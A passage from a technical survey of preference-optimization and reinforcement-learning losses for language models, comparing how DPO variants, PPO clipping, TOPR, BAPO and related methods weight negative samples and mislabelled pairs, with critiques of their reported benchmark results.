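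BPO's benchmark gains are smaller than its abstract claims. The abstract reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.0% with DPO to 46.7% with BPO. In the results table, 35.0% is the score of the untrained base model, and DPO scores 41.0%. The 46.7% matches a BPO run with a hinge loss. With DPO's logistic loss, BPO scored 44.5%, slightly below the 44.9% of DPOP, an older method that penalises a fall in the chosen response's likelihood.

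Most of BPO's 5.7-point average lead over DPO comes from AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems. BPO solved nine and DPO two, which accounts for 4.7 points of the lead. On Minerva Math, DPO was 8 points ahead. BPO also beat DPO on three other models, by 6 to 10 points, so it probably helps on this kind of data.

### One factor per pair

A constant factor also weakens the push on rejected responses that the model still finds likely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reduce it only for unlikely ones, where the squeezing effect is strongest. Their method, Gate-DPO, summarises the rejected response's token probabilities in a single number, s. The sequence version uses their geometric mean. The token version uses their 10th percentile, which can reveal a few very unlikely tokens that the mean hides. In place of f, the loss then has the gate

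g = σ( 50 · (s − τ) )

The threshold τ is 0.10 for the sequence version and 0.005 for the token version, and the constant 50 sets the steepness. Both versions produce one gate for the whole response. Computing the gate adds less than 5% to training time.

The program detaches g, meaning that it treats g as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise training could lower the loss by changing the gate g. Once the rejected response has lost probability, the term −g · log r is positive and grows with g, and the model can increase g by making the rejected response more likely. For example, if the geometric mean has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, the rejected weight should be half the chosen weight. Without detaching, it would be −0.87 times the chosen weight, and training would make the rejected response more likely again.

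Because s cannot be negative, g has a minimum of σ(−50τ). This is about 0.7% for the sequence version and 44% for the token version, so the token gate never removes more than 56% of the rejected term.

The next table shows the sequence gate for a ten-token rejected response as its mean token probability falls from 0.3 to 0.02, which lowers the response's log-probability by 27. β is 0.1, and the chosen response's probability stays the same.

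| Mean token probability | Gate | DPO's weight on both responses | Gate-DPO's chosen weight | Gate-DPO's rejected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.014 | 0.047 | 0.004 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.001 |

Under DPO, both weights shrink to an eighth of their starting value. Under Gate-DPO, the rejected weight almost vanishes, while the chosen weight dips and then recovers, because the fall in the rejected response's likelihood no longer counts toward the margin once the gate closes. The chosen response therefore keeps its learning signal for longer. Mouiche and Bahi tracked the shared coefficient on held-out pairs for eight combinations of model and dataset, and gating slowed its decline in seven. For the small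 model Pythia-410M, the coefficient fell by 44% under DPO and by 25% with the sequence gate.

BDPO's gate depends on how far the log-probability of the whole response has fallen, so it would already have dropped to 0.02 in the second row. Gate-DPO's gate depends on how likely the response is now. If a 100-token response loses 26 in log-probability, its mean token probability only falls from 0.30 to 0.23, and the gate stays open. For responses of ordinary length, Gate-DPO's gate therefore closes mostly for those that were unlikely under the model from the start.

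### What the gate achieves

Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then measured how much log-probability different kinds of text had gained or lost since supervised fine-tuning:

| Method | Margin (without β) | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
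| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence | 8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token | 8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

DPO produced a large margin but did badly on every other measure. IPO, whose loss aims for a fixed gap, reached the same margin as the sequence gate but lowered the probability of chosen and unrelated text more than the gate did.

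Cal-DPO was the closest rival. It adds two squared terms to DPO's loss:

( log r_w − 1/(2β) )² + ( log r + 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.1, these terms pull the chosen log-ratio towards +5 and the rejected one towards −5, pushing the rejected one back up if it falls below −5. At the start, each squared term has a weight of 10, two hundred times DPO's 0.05, so Cal-DPO mostly fits fixed targets. Adding the sequence gate to Cal-DPO raised the chosen figure only from +1.03 to +1.51, while adding it to DPO-Shift raised the figure from −10.60 to +1.23.

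That comparison is weak evidence on whether a factor per pair beats a constant one. DPO-Shift barely reduced the fall of rejected responses here, so its factor was presumably close to 1, while the gates averaged between about 0.6 and 0.7. A constant factor of 0.65 would have been a better control, and one of Mouiche and Bahi's tests suggests it might have done well. They varied the steepness from 10 to 90, and the chosen responses gained between 3.7 and 4.2 at every setting. That includes 10, where the token gate scales very different responses by similar amounts (0.49 when the 10th percentile is zero and 0.61 when it is 0.05).

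Mouiche and Bahi report different results in their sensitivity tests and main table for what they describe as the same training budget, and they do not explain the difference. In the sensitivity tests, the change for chosen responses is −4.84 for DPO and +3.50 for the sequence gate at its default settings. In the main table, the values are −11.90 and +1.17. The direction of the effect is the same in both, but its size is uncertain.

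The method works across a wide range of thresholds. The probability of chosen responses rose and that of rejected responses fell at every τ tested, from 0.05 to 0.20 for the sequence gate and from 0.001 to 0.01 for the token gate. With the sequence gate, the gain for chosen responses was still growing at 0.20, the highest value tested. The probability of chosen responses is therefore a poor guide to the best threshold, since it can keep rising as the rejected responses lose all influence.

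In larger models, DPO sometimes barely lowered the probability of chosen responses. On Anthropic-HH, their log-probability fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only by 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. With gating, the chosen responses gained probability in both models and on both datasets tested. The token gate changed the log-probability of rejected responses only slightly, by −0.77 for Qwen and +0.08 for LLaMA. Mouiche and Bahi attribute the slight rise in LLaMA to overlap with the chosen response's gradient, which the gate does not weaken.

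Log-likelihoods measure the probability the model assigns to texts that someone else wrote, so they can't show whether its own answers are better, and displacement can be benign. The "unrelated" group also includes sentences with their words shuffled, for which a fall in likelihood is harmless. Pairwise judgements measure answer quality more directly, but Mouiche and Bahi used only 30 prompts. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 chose whichever response was closer in meaning to a reference answer, and the gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time in each of the 32 comparisons.

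With 30 prompts, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so only the highest win rates are distinguishable from chance. The 32 comparisons reuse the same prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Mouiche and Bahi describe two rounds of judging, which gives 60 judgments, but the two extreme percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of wins. Both kinds of model often wrote repetitive text, and in one example the judge preferred a DPO answer that repeated "flat" more than 50 times.

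### One factor per token

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem may contain many correct steps, and a factor for the whole response weakens the push on the error as much as on those steps. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, give each rejected token its own weight. For every token they compute the gradient of its log-probability and take the inner product with two other gradients: that of the chosen response in the same pair, and the average over all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger product is the token's score, s_t, and its weight is

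w_t = σ( −s_t / max |s| )

where the maximum runs over the tokens of the same response. A high score means that pushing the token down would also push down chosen text, so the token gets a small weight. The scaled scores lie between −1 and 1, which limits the weights to the range from 0.27 to 0.73. Even a token that conflicts completely with the chosen response therefore loses over a quarter of its DPO penalty.

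For example, a rejected response might have three tokens with scores of 4, 1 and −2, all computed from the chosen response in the same pair. In DPO, these scores add up to a drag of 3 on the chosen response. Weighting the tokens by 0.27, 0.44 and 0.62 respectively reduces the drag to 0.27, whereas multiplying every score by the average weight, 0.44, would reduce it only to 1.33.

Separate gradients over all 7 billion parameters would take too much computation, so Dutulescu and colleagues measure them on a small adapter, a set of about 160 million extra parameters attached to the model. They compute the weights once, before training, and then keep them fixed. Computing them for 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, more than the 40 hours of a training run. In one rejected answer, which classified oxides, the token "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was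 wrong.

In the main comparison, on OLMo 3 7B, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 41.02, but GAW-PO's learning rate was five times as high. In a separate sweep over β with the same learning rate for both, the two methods performed similarly at the higher values of β, but DPO deteriorated quickly below 0.02. At β = 0.002, DPO had lost almost all its ability, while GAW-PO reached its best average, which was higher than DPO's best at any β.

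At that setting, Dutulescu and colleagues ran the control that the Gate-DPO experiments lack:

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

The constant factor alone prevented the collapse. The calculation for DPO-Shift gives a possible reason. DPO's gradient weight fades very late at such a low β, but with a factor near one half, the loss rises when the probabilities of both responses fall together.

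Targeting the weights added another 2.1 points, over half of which came from HumanEval+. Scores on that benchmark seem unstable at this β. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the dataset's average chosen gradient with the averages of two clusters, the HumanEval+ score dropped to 63.01, close to the score with a constant factor, but it stayed above 75 with four or eight clusters. The gain from targeting looks real, but it is much smaller than the gain from scaling down the rejected gradient at all.

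### Several rejected responses per prompt

Recommendation systems often have many negatives for each positive example, because users skip most items. DMPO, a version of DPO for this case, averages the negatives' log-ratios in its margin. *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding negatives helped at first, but beyond a certain number the recommendations got worse while the training loss kept falling.

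They attribute this to easy negatives, which are already less likely under the model than the positive item. Easy negatives far outnumber hard ones and dominate the averaged gradient. Hard negatives are about as likely as the positive item, or more likely. During a DMPO run, the share of hard negatives rose from 6.3% to 7.6%, although training should have reduced it.

The shared coefficient makes the problem worse. Suppose β is 0.1 and nine of ten negatives have fallen by 60 in log-probability, while the tenth and the positive item have not changed. The average fall is 54 and the margin is 5.4, so the coefficient is below 1% of its starting value. The tenth negative then receives almost no gradient, even though the model has not yet learned to reject it.

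Hu and colleagues' method, DynamicPO, drops the easy negatives from each update, in effect scaling each negative by 0 or 1. If any negatives are more likely than the positive item, training uses only those. Otherwise, the method groups the negatives into three clusters by log-likelihood and keeps the most likely cluster. It also gives each remaining negative its own β, with smaller values for harder negatives.

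A smaller β also weakens the initial push, so this second step does not simply strengthen the signal from hard negatives. Hu and colleagues report that the full method prevents the collapse and improves accuracy on datasets of music, books and video games. In these tests, the model picks the right item from 21 candidates, which is very different from writing an open-ended answer.

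## Capping negative samples in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses during training, and a reward model or a checking program scores each one. No response needs a partner. REINFORCE, the basic method, multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by a single number called the advantage, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as the reward minus a baseline:

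update direction = A · ∇log π(y | x), where A = R − b

The baseline b is usually the average reward for the prompt. Training raises the probability of responses whose reward R is above average and lowers the probability of those below average, which have a negative advantage A and are treated like rejected responses in DPO. REINFORCE weights a below-average response by |A| no matter how unlikely it has become, whereas DPO's coefficient shrinks as the model learns to prefer the chosen response over the rejected one.

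Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the advantages sum to zero. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage.

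### Fresh and stale samples

Let μ be the policy that generated the samples. The importance ratio of a sample is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under μ:

r = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

This is the same r as in the earlier losses, but with μ in place of the reference model. It equals 1 for a fresh sample and moves away from 1 as training continues on the same data.

Suppose a wrong answer had a probability of 0.1 when μ generated the data and has since fallen to 0.001. Fresh sampling would now produce it once in 1,000 responses, but the old data still contain it once in 10. Each copy still pushes its probability down with full weight, so the total push is a hundred times stronger than it would be with fresh samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on fresh samples avoids this problem because a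 suppressed response rarely appears in the data again. A cap therefore matters most when the data are stale. DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset, so its data are stale from the start.

Importance sampling corrects the mismatch exactly by multiplying each sample's weight by r. In the example, r is 0.01, which cancels the factor of one hundred. The method's weakness is that r can also become very large.

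Reinforcement learning often uses stale data because fresh samples are slow to collect. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that scoring a response can take minutes or hours when the task involves running code or browsing the web. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on increasingly stale samples. As the data aged, the model's outputs became less varied and training became less stable, collapsing in the worst case.

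### PPO's clip in four cases

PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO takes its objective, limits how much a stale sample can contribute. For each token, it maximises

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where the clip function moves any r outside the range to the nearest end of it, and ε is often 0.2. For a negative advantage, multiplying by A reverses the order of the two terms, so the smaller product comes from the larger ratio. The objective simplifies to

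A · max( r, 1 − ε )

Below 1 − ε this is constant and has no gradient. Above 1 − ε it is r·A, and since ∇r = r ∇log π, the token's log-probability gradient has the weight r·A. These are the four cases for ε = 0.2:

| Advantage | r | r·A | Clipped r·A | Smaller of the two | Weight on ∇log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
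| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

PPO stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once that probability has fallen by 20%. It has no such limit when the token has become more likely. The weight on the token's gradient then grows in proportion to r, the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. With an advantage of −1, the weight at r = 10 is −10.

For negative advantages, PPO clips the ratio r only on the lower side, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) correctly states. *KLip-PPO* (2026) adds that the penalty on the upper side grows without bound. Descriptions of PPO often get this wrong. Le Roux and colleagues, for example, write that the gradient is zero whenever r leaves the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, but that holds in only two of the four combinations of advantage sign and side of the range. Leaving the upper side unclipped lets PPO correct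 a bad token whose probability has risen, but the correction can be too large. The ratio cannot exceed 1/μ, where μ is the token's original probability, so a token that started at 0.5 can reach a weight of at most 2, but one that rises from 0.01 to 0.5 has a weight of 50.

PPO's lower clip limits how much a bad token's probability falls in each round of sampling, but not how much it falls over many rounds. Each new round resets r to 1, so a token can lose another 20% every round and end up at 11% of its original probability after ten. The floor in BDPO doesn't reset, because it is defined relative to a reference model that never changes.

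### The second clip

Dual-clip PPO adds a limit for the fourth case. When A is negative, it maximises

max( min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ), c·A ), with c > 1

For r above c, the objective is the constant c·A. *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) introduced a similar upper bound after finding that very large ratios with negative advantages destabilised training. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the dual clip for language models.

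The second clip makes the objective constant once r exceeds c, so the gradient drops to zero instead of staying at its maximum. With c = 3, a bad token at r = 2.9 gets a weight of −2.9, and one at r = 3.1 gets a weight of zero. According to *UP* (2026), training can therefore lower a bad token's probability only while r is between 1 − ε and c. The bad tokens whose probabilities have risen the most get no gradient until the next round of sampling.

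*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues that GRPO needs an upper limit on the ratio for negative samples more than PPO does. PPO normally estimates a separate advantage for each token, so a useful token seldom gets a large negative one. GRPO gives the same negative advantage to every token in a wrong answer, including those in its correct steps. If correct answers in the batch contain the same steps, training on them raises these tokens' ratios, and training on the wrong answer then lowers their probabilities more strongly.

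### TOPR: a weight that follows the probability

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) treats good and bad samples differently. With R as the reward after any baseline has been subtracted, the weights on ∇log π are

R for a positive sample, and min(r, 1) · R for a negative one

Here r is the ratio for the whole response. A negative sample that has become less likely gets the importance-sampling weight, so its update matches the one it would get from fresh data. A negative sample that has become more likely keeps a weight of R, so its update neither grows without bound nor vanishes.

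Positive samples do not get the factor r because it would slow the recovery of good answers that have lost probability. BNF has this weakness on chosen tokens.

The next table gives the factor that multiplies a negative sample's weight under each rule, with BDPO's gate for comparison. PPO applies its rule to single tokens, and the other methods apply theirs to whole responses.

| r | Plain REINFORCE | PPO, ε = 0.2 | Dual clip, c = 3 | TOPR | BDPO's gate, λ = 0.5 |
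|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

For small r, BDPO's gate λr/(λr + 1 − λ) is close to r·λ/(1 − λ), which equals r at λ = 0.5. TOPR and BDPO therefore fade at the same rate, although TOPR's weight comes from importance sampling and BDPO's comes from a floor under DPO's score. This means TOPR is also sensitive to response length, as BDPO is.

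Le Roux and colleagues proved that the weight on a bad response must fade all the way to zero for the objective to have an upper limit. With plain REINFORCE on stale data, each bad response with a reward of −1 contributes −log r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero. TOPR's objective for the same response is −r, so reducing r from 1 to 0 gains only 1. If the weight stopped fading at any positive value, even 0.01, the objective would be logarithmic below that point and would again have no upper limit.

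### What TOPR's experiments found

Le Roux and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to sample 16 solutions to each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. They then trained the model on these solutions for one epoch without sampling new ones. They gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of −1, and used no KL penalty.

Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions were invalid because they lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer. PPO soon stopped improving. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR, the only one of the four methods that substantially reduced invalid solutions.

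PPO's poor result may partly reflect the paper's definition of PPO, which uses the probability ratio of the whole response. A 200-token response reaches r = 0.8 when each token has lost only 0.11% of its probability. The usual token-level version would let each token's probability fall by 20% before clipping removed its gradient.

Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but produced a clearly less accurate model than TOPR, which also used the incorrect ones. The gain came mainly from problems that the model had rarely or never solved. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, TOPR almost doubled the base model's accuracy.

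Replacing truncation with ordinary importance sampling for all samples gave final accuracy as good as TOPR's in the default setting, but the average gradient grew as the data became more stale. The software limited the effect of these larger gradients by scaling down any gradient with a norm above 1, and only about a third of the samples were negative. With that limit raised to 100 and the share of negatives raised to 60%, TOPR still improved on the base model, whereas untruncated training made it worse. At the end of training, 31% of the untruncated model's solutions were bad, compared with 12% for the base model.

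This experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the fading weight. Ordinary importance sampling also multiplies a suppressed response's weight by r, so both versions treat such responses alike. They differ for negative samples with r above 1 and for positive samples. Without truncation, a good 200-token answer whose tokens have each gained 2% in probability has a weight of about 52. Positive samples may therefore have caused the growing gradients. The collapse of plain REINFORCE, where negative weights don't fade, is better evidence for TOPR's cap on suppressed responses.

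A variant of TOPR that also applied min(r, 1) to positive samples reached a slightly higher peak accuracy than TOPR. It did worse when positive samples were scarce, because good answers that had lost probability could not regain it.

### Lowering the baseline

Lowering the baseline also weakens the push on negative samples. Lowering it by δ adds δ · ∇log π to the update for every sample, good or bad. This term averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so it changes the average update only when the samples are stale. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets the added term as imitation of an older version of the model.

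Arnal and colleagues call the resulting method Asymmetric REINFORCE, or AsymRE. They proved what it converges to when μ stays fixed and every response has its own logit. Let V be the baseline and V_μ the average reward under μ. If V is below V_μ, the final policy is

π*(y) = max( 0, μ(y)·(R(y) − V) − τ ) / ( V_μ − V )

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula is easiest to follow in a small case. Suppose that μ gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.5 and two correct answers 0.3 and 0.2, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. V_μ is then 0.5, and training ends here:

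| Baseline V | Wrong answer | First correct answer | Second correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a baseline of zero, training ignores the wrong answer and imitates the correct ones. A higher baseline lowers the wrong answer's probability, and the freed probability goes to the correct answer that was already more likely, as in the squeezing effect. At a baseline of 0.45, the less likely correct answer has disappeared, so the model could no longer find it even if it were the better of the two. Once the baseline V reaches V_μ, the final policy usually puts all its probability on a single response, and its average reward can be lower than before training.

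The usual baseline, the average reward, is exactly at this boundary, where the negative advantages add up to as much as the positive ones. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the same boundary by a different route in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*. In their analysis, p is the sum of the positive advantages in a fixed dataset, and q is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. A stable final policy can exist if q is smaller than p. If the two are equal, the policy generally keeps drifting, and if q is larger, no stable final policy exists.

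A very low baseline makes learning safe but slow, so Arnal and colleagues recommend one somewhat below the average reward. They report that training runs with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B models supported this choice. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) connects the lower baseline with pessimism, a standard precaution against overrating responses that the data barely cover when reinforcement learning uses fixed data.

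By contrast, TOPR's experiments seem to favor giving negative samples more total weight than positive ones. Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline to change the effective share of positive samples, which is their share of the total weight at the start. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was highest when this share was between 10% and 20%, and it fell markedly above 50%. A baseline equal to the average reward gives a share of 50%, so the best baselines were above the average.

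In AsymRE a negative sample always keeps its full weight, so the total negative weight has to stay below the positive one, whereas in TOPR a negative sample loses weight as its response becomes less likely, which makes it safe to start with many more negatives. Le Roux and colleagues also used this tolerance for negatives when choosing training data. For each problem they kept only the first correct solution out of 64 and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Over several rounds of sampling and training, this raised accuracy on GSM8K to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for solutions picked at random. It helped less in early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were rare.

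### Moving the clip bounds during training

GRPO's advantages sum to zero for each prompt, but its updates may still be unbalanced because the loss adds up over tokens and wrong answers tend to be longer. If the two correct answers in the earlier group have 500 tokens each and the six wrong ones have 1,000 each, the correct answers supply a third of the total weight. Xi and colleagues found that negative tokens dominated both the token count and the loss in their runs. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a related imbalance in asynchronous training, where positive and negative responses can drift to different average log-probabilities and no longer cancel in the loss.

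Xi and colleagues first adjusted PPO's two clipping bounds by hand. Raising the upper bound, which lets positive tokens gain more probability, improved performance and kept the outputs more varied. Reducing the lower bound, which lets negative tokens lose more probability, hurt performance and made the outputs less varied.

Balanced Policy Optimization with Adaptive Clipping (BAPO) adjusts the clipping bounds automatically. For each update, the lower bound starts at 0.6 and the upper bound at 1.2. BAPO raises them in small steps, to at most 0.9 and 3.0, until positive tokens contribute a target share of the loss, set to 0.4. With the lower bound at 0.9, a negative token stops contributing to the update after losing 10% of its probability instead of 40%. BAPO still doesn't limit the weight of a negative token with a large probability ratio r.

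(The printed formula for the share adds positive and negative terms with their signs before taking the absolute value, so they partly cancel in the denominator. Taken literally, it reaches 0.4 when positive tokens supply only 22% of the total, which matters to anyone implementing the method from the formula.)

Large probability ratios are a more plausible cause of exploding gradients than the one Xi and colleagues propose. They attribute the problem to negative tokens whose probability approaches zero, because the logarithm then goes to minus infinity. This is doubtful because the gradient on the logits stays bounded, as it does in DPO and as Huo and colleagues also prove. PPO's lower clip also removes such tokens once their probability has fallen far enough.

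The main results come from two years of the 30-problem AIME contest. Scores are averages over 16 attempts:

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 66.9 | 59.0 |
| 7B, GRPO | 69.2 | 59.2 |
| 7B, BAPO | 70.8 | 62.5 |
| 32B, supervised fine-tuning only | 84.4 | 78.1 |
| 32B, GRPO | 84.6 | 78.8 |
| 32B, BAPO | 87.1 | 80.0 |

BAPO beat GRPO by 1.2 to 3.3 points in all four comparisons, but a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The 32B model already had most of its lead over well-known systems such as o3-mini before reinforcement learning. The difference between the methods was larger on MATH, which is a larger test. There, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 66.0 with BAPO and 58.4 with GRPO.

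BAPO also beat a fixed higher upper bound at every level of staleness tested. This doesn't show whether the tighter limit on negative tokens helped, because BAPO may also raise the upper bound far above the usual fixed value of 1.28.

### Fading by current probability

TOPR measures how far a response has fallen since μ generated it. Huo and colleagues' method, Dynamic Remoteness-Aware Policy Optimization (DRPO), considers only how unlikely the sample is now. It leaves a negative sample's weight unchanged while −log π is below a threshold τ and multiplies it by

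exp( −λ · ( −log π − τ ) / c )

beyond that, where λ and c set how fast the weight fades. With p₀ = e^(−τ), this factor equals (π/p₀)^(λ/c). If λ equals c, the weight is proportional to the probability, as in TOPR, but fading starts at the fixed probability p₀ instead of at μ. For a threshold of p₀ = 0.05, a token that has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 keeps its full weight under DRPO. Applied to single tokens, TOPR's rule would leave 20%. A token that started at 0.005 has a weight of 10% from its first update under DRPO and 100% under TOPR. DRPO thus relates to TOPR as Gate-DPO does to BDPO, and it weakens the pushes that cause the most squeezing.

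Both rules change how fast a suppressed token's probability falls. With a constant weight, each update on an already unlikely token divides its probability by roughly the same number, so the probability shrinks exponentially. When the weight is proportional to the probability, each update reduces the probability by a smaller proportion than the one before, and it falls roughly as one over the number of updates.

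Huo and colleagues also compared fading with scaling all negative samples by a constant factor. The constant must be small enough to bring the total negative weight below the total positive weight, so it needs tuning for each dataset. For Gaussian policies, which choose continuous actions such as a robot's movements, they proved that fading restores stability at any fixed ratio of negative to positive weight.

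The theory assumes a fixed dataset that training reuses indefinitely, and it concerns stability, not the quality of the answers. In controlled experiments that varied the strength of negative updates, pushing the model moderately beyond where positive samples alone would take it can raise the reward on held-out data.

### Harm that fresh sampling does not prevent

Fresh sampling stops training from repeatedly pushing down responses the model no longer gives, but penalizing wrong answers can still lower the probability of correct ones that resemble them. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each mathematics question, kept the questions with both correct and wrong answers, and applied a single GRPO update per question, resetting the model each time. The log-probability of the correct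 answers often barely rose, and for many questions on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it fell. When they set all negative advantages to zero, the log-probability of the correct answers usually rose much more.

Penalising the correct steps in a wrong answer can also lower the probability of correct answers that use them, an effect called lazy likelihood displacement. It was worst where wrong answers were nearly right. In one example, the model listed the odd primes below 30 but left out 29, so it answered 8 instead of 9.

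Caps based on the importance ratio r can't help here, because r is 1 in a fresh sample, so PPO, dual-clip PPO and TOPR all give it full weight. Deng and colleagues instead estimate how much lowering the probability of each token in a wrong answer would hurt the group's correct answers, using the similarity of hidden embeddings and of prediction errors. They reduce the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. In the single-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens raised the gain for correct answers on every question, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only a little.

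Benchmark averages over five mathematics tests improved as well:

| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO | GRPO with reduced token penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| 1.5B | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Math 1.5B | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Math 1.5B, harder training questions | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| 3B | 33.88 | 36.30 |

These gains are fragile, and weaker evidence than the single-update test, because two of the tests are very small but count as much as the others. The 3B model's entire gain corresponds to five more correct answers on the AMC contest problems, and most of the 0.8-point gain in the third row corresponds to one AIME problem.

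Dropping negative samples altogether lowered the Math 1.5B model's average from 41.14 to 39.84, although one AIME problem again accounts for about half of the difference.

Later work examines what makes the displacement worse. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call a search engine while answering, and derives that the effect is larger when wrong answers are unlikely under the model or similar to correct ones. *ANCORA* (2026) points to the small number of samples. A group contains only a few of the many possible wrong answers, so those few receive the whole penalty, and correct answers that share features with them also lose probability.

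## Limiting the influence of mislabelled pairs

The caps described so far weaken the push on rejected responses that the model has already made unlikely. Wrong labels cause trouble at the opposite end of the loss. In a mislabelled pair, the response marked as rejected is really the better one. As the model learns from the correctly labelled pairs, it comes to favour that response, so the pair's margin turns negative and DPO's weight, β σ(−m), rises towards its maximum. DPO therefore pushes hardest on the pairs whose labels the model has most reason to doubt. (BDPO's floor gives no protection, because it acts on rejected responses that have lost probability.)

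Estimates of how often labels are wrong vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%, while *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40%. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example of a wrong label from UltraFeedback data. The prompt asked for the number of a topic and nothing else. The chosen answer gave the right number but then invented many more problems, some with wrong solutions. The rejected answer also gave the right number and followed the instructions much more closely.

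### Influence functions

Robust statistics studies how far bad data can move an estimate. A single extreme value can move an average by any amount but a median only a little. Some estimators ignore extreme values. Statisticians call these *redescending* because a data point's influence rises as the point moves away from the others and then falls back to zero.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, applied this idea to preference losses. Suppose that a share ε of the pairs have swapped labels, and let θ be the parameters that minimise the average loss. The influence function is the rate at which θ changes as ε rises from zero. At the minimum the average gradient is zero:

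(1 − ε) · G_clean(θ) + ε · G_flip(θ) = 0

Differentiating at ε = 0, where G_clean is itself zero, gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · G_flip

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on clean data, and G_flip is the average gradient on the mislabelled pairs. H does not depend on those pairs, so their influence is limited only if the loss gives them a small weight. A loss is redescending if a mislabelled pair's influence goes to zero as its margin goes to minus infinity.

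DPO's loss is not. With β at 0.1, its weight at a margin of −5 is 0.099, just below the maximum of 0.1. IPO is worse, since its weight keeps growing as the margin falls and is 11 times its starting value at this point. A simple loss with the redescending property is the sigmoid loss:

L = 1 − σ(m), with weight β σ(m) σ(−m)

This loss has a weight of 0.0007 at a margin of −5. KTO and APO-zero also flatten at large negative margins. The table gives the weights at β = 0.1 for these and four other losses explained below. Each weight multiplies the gradients of both responses.

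| Loss | m = −5 | −2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 5 |
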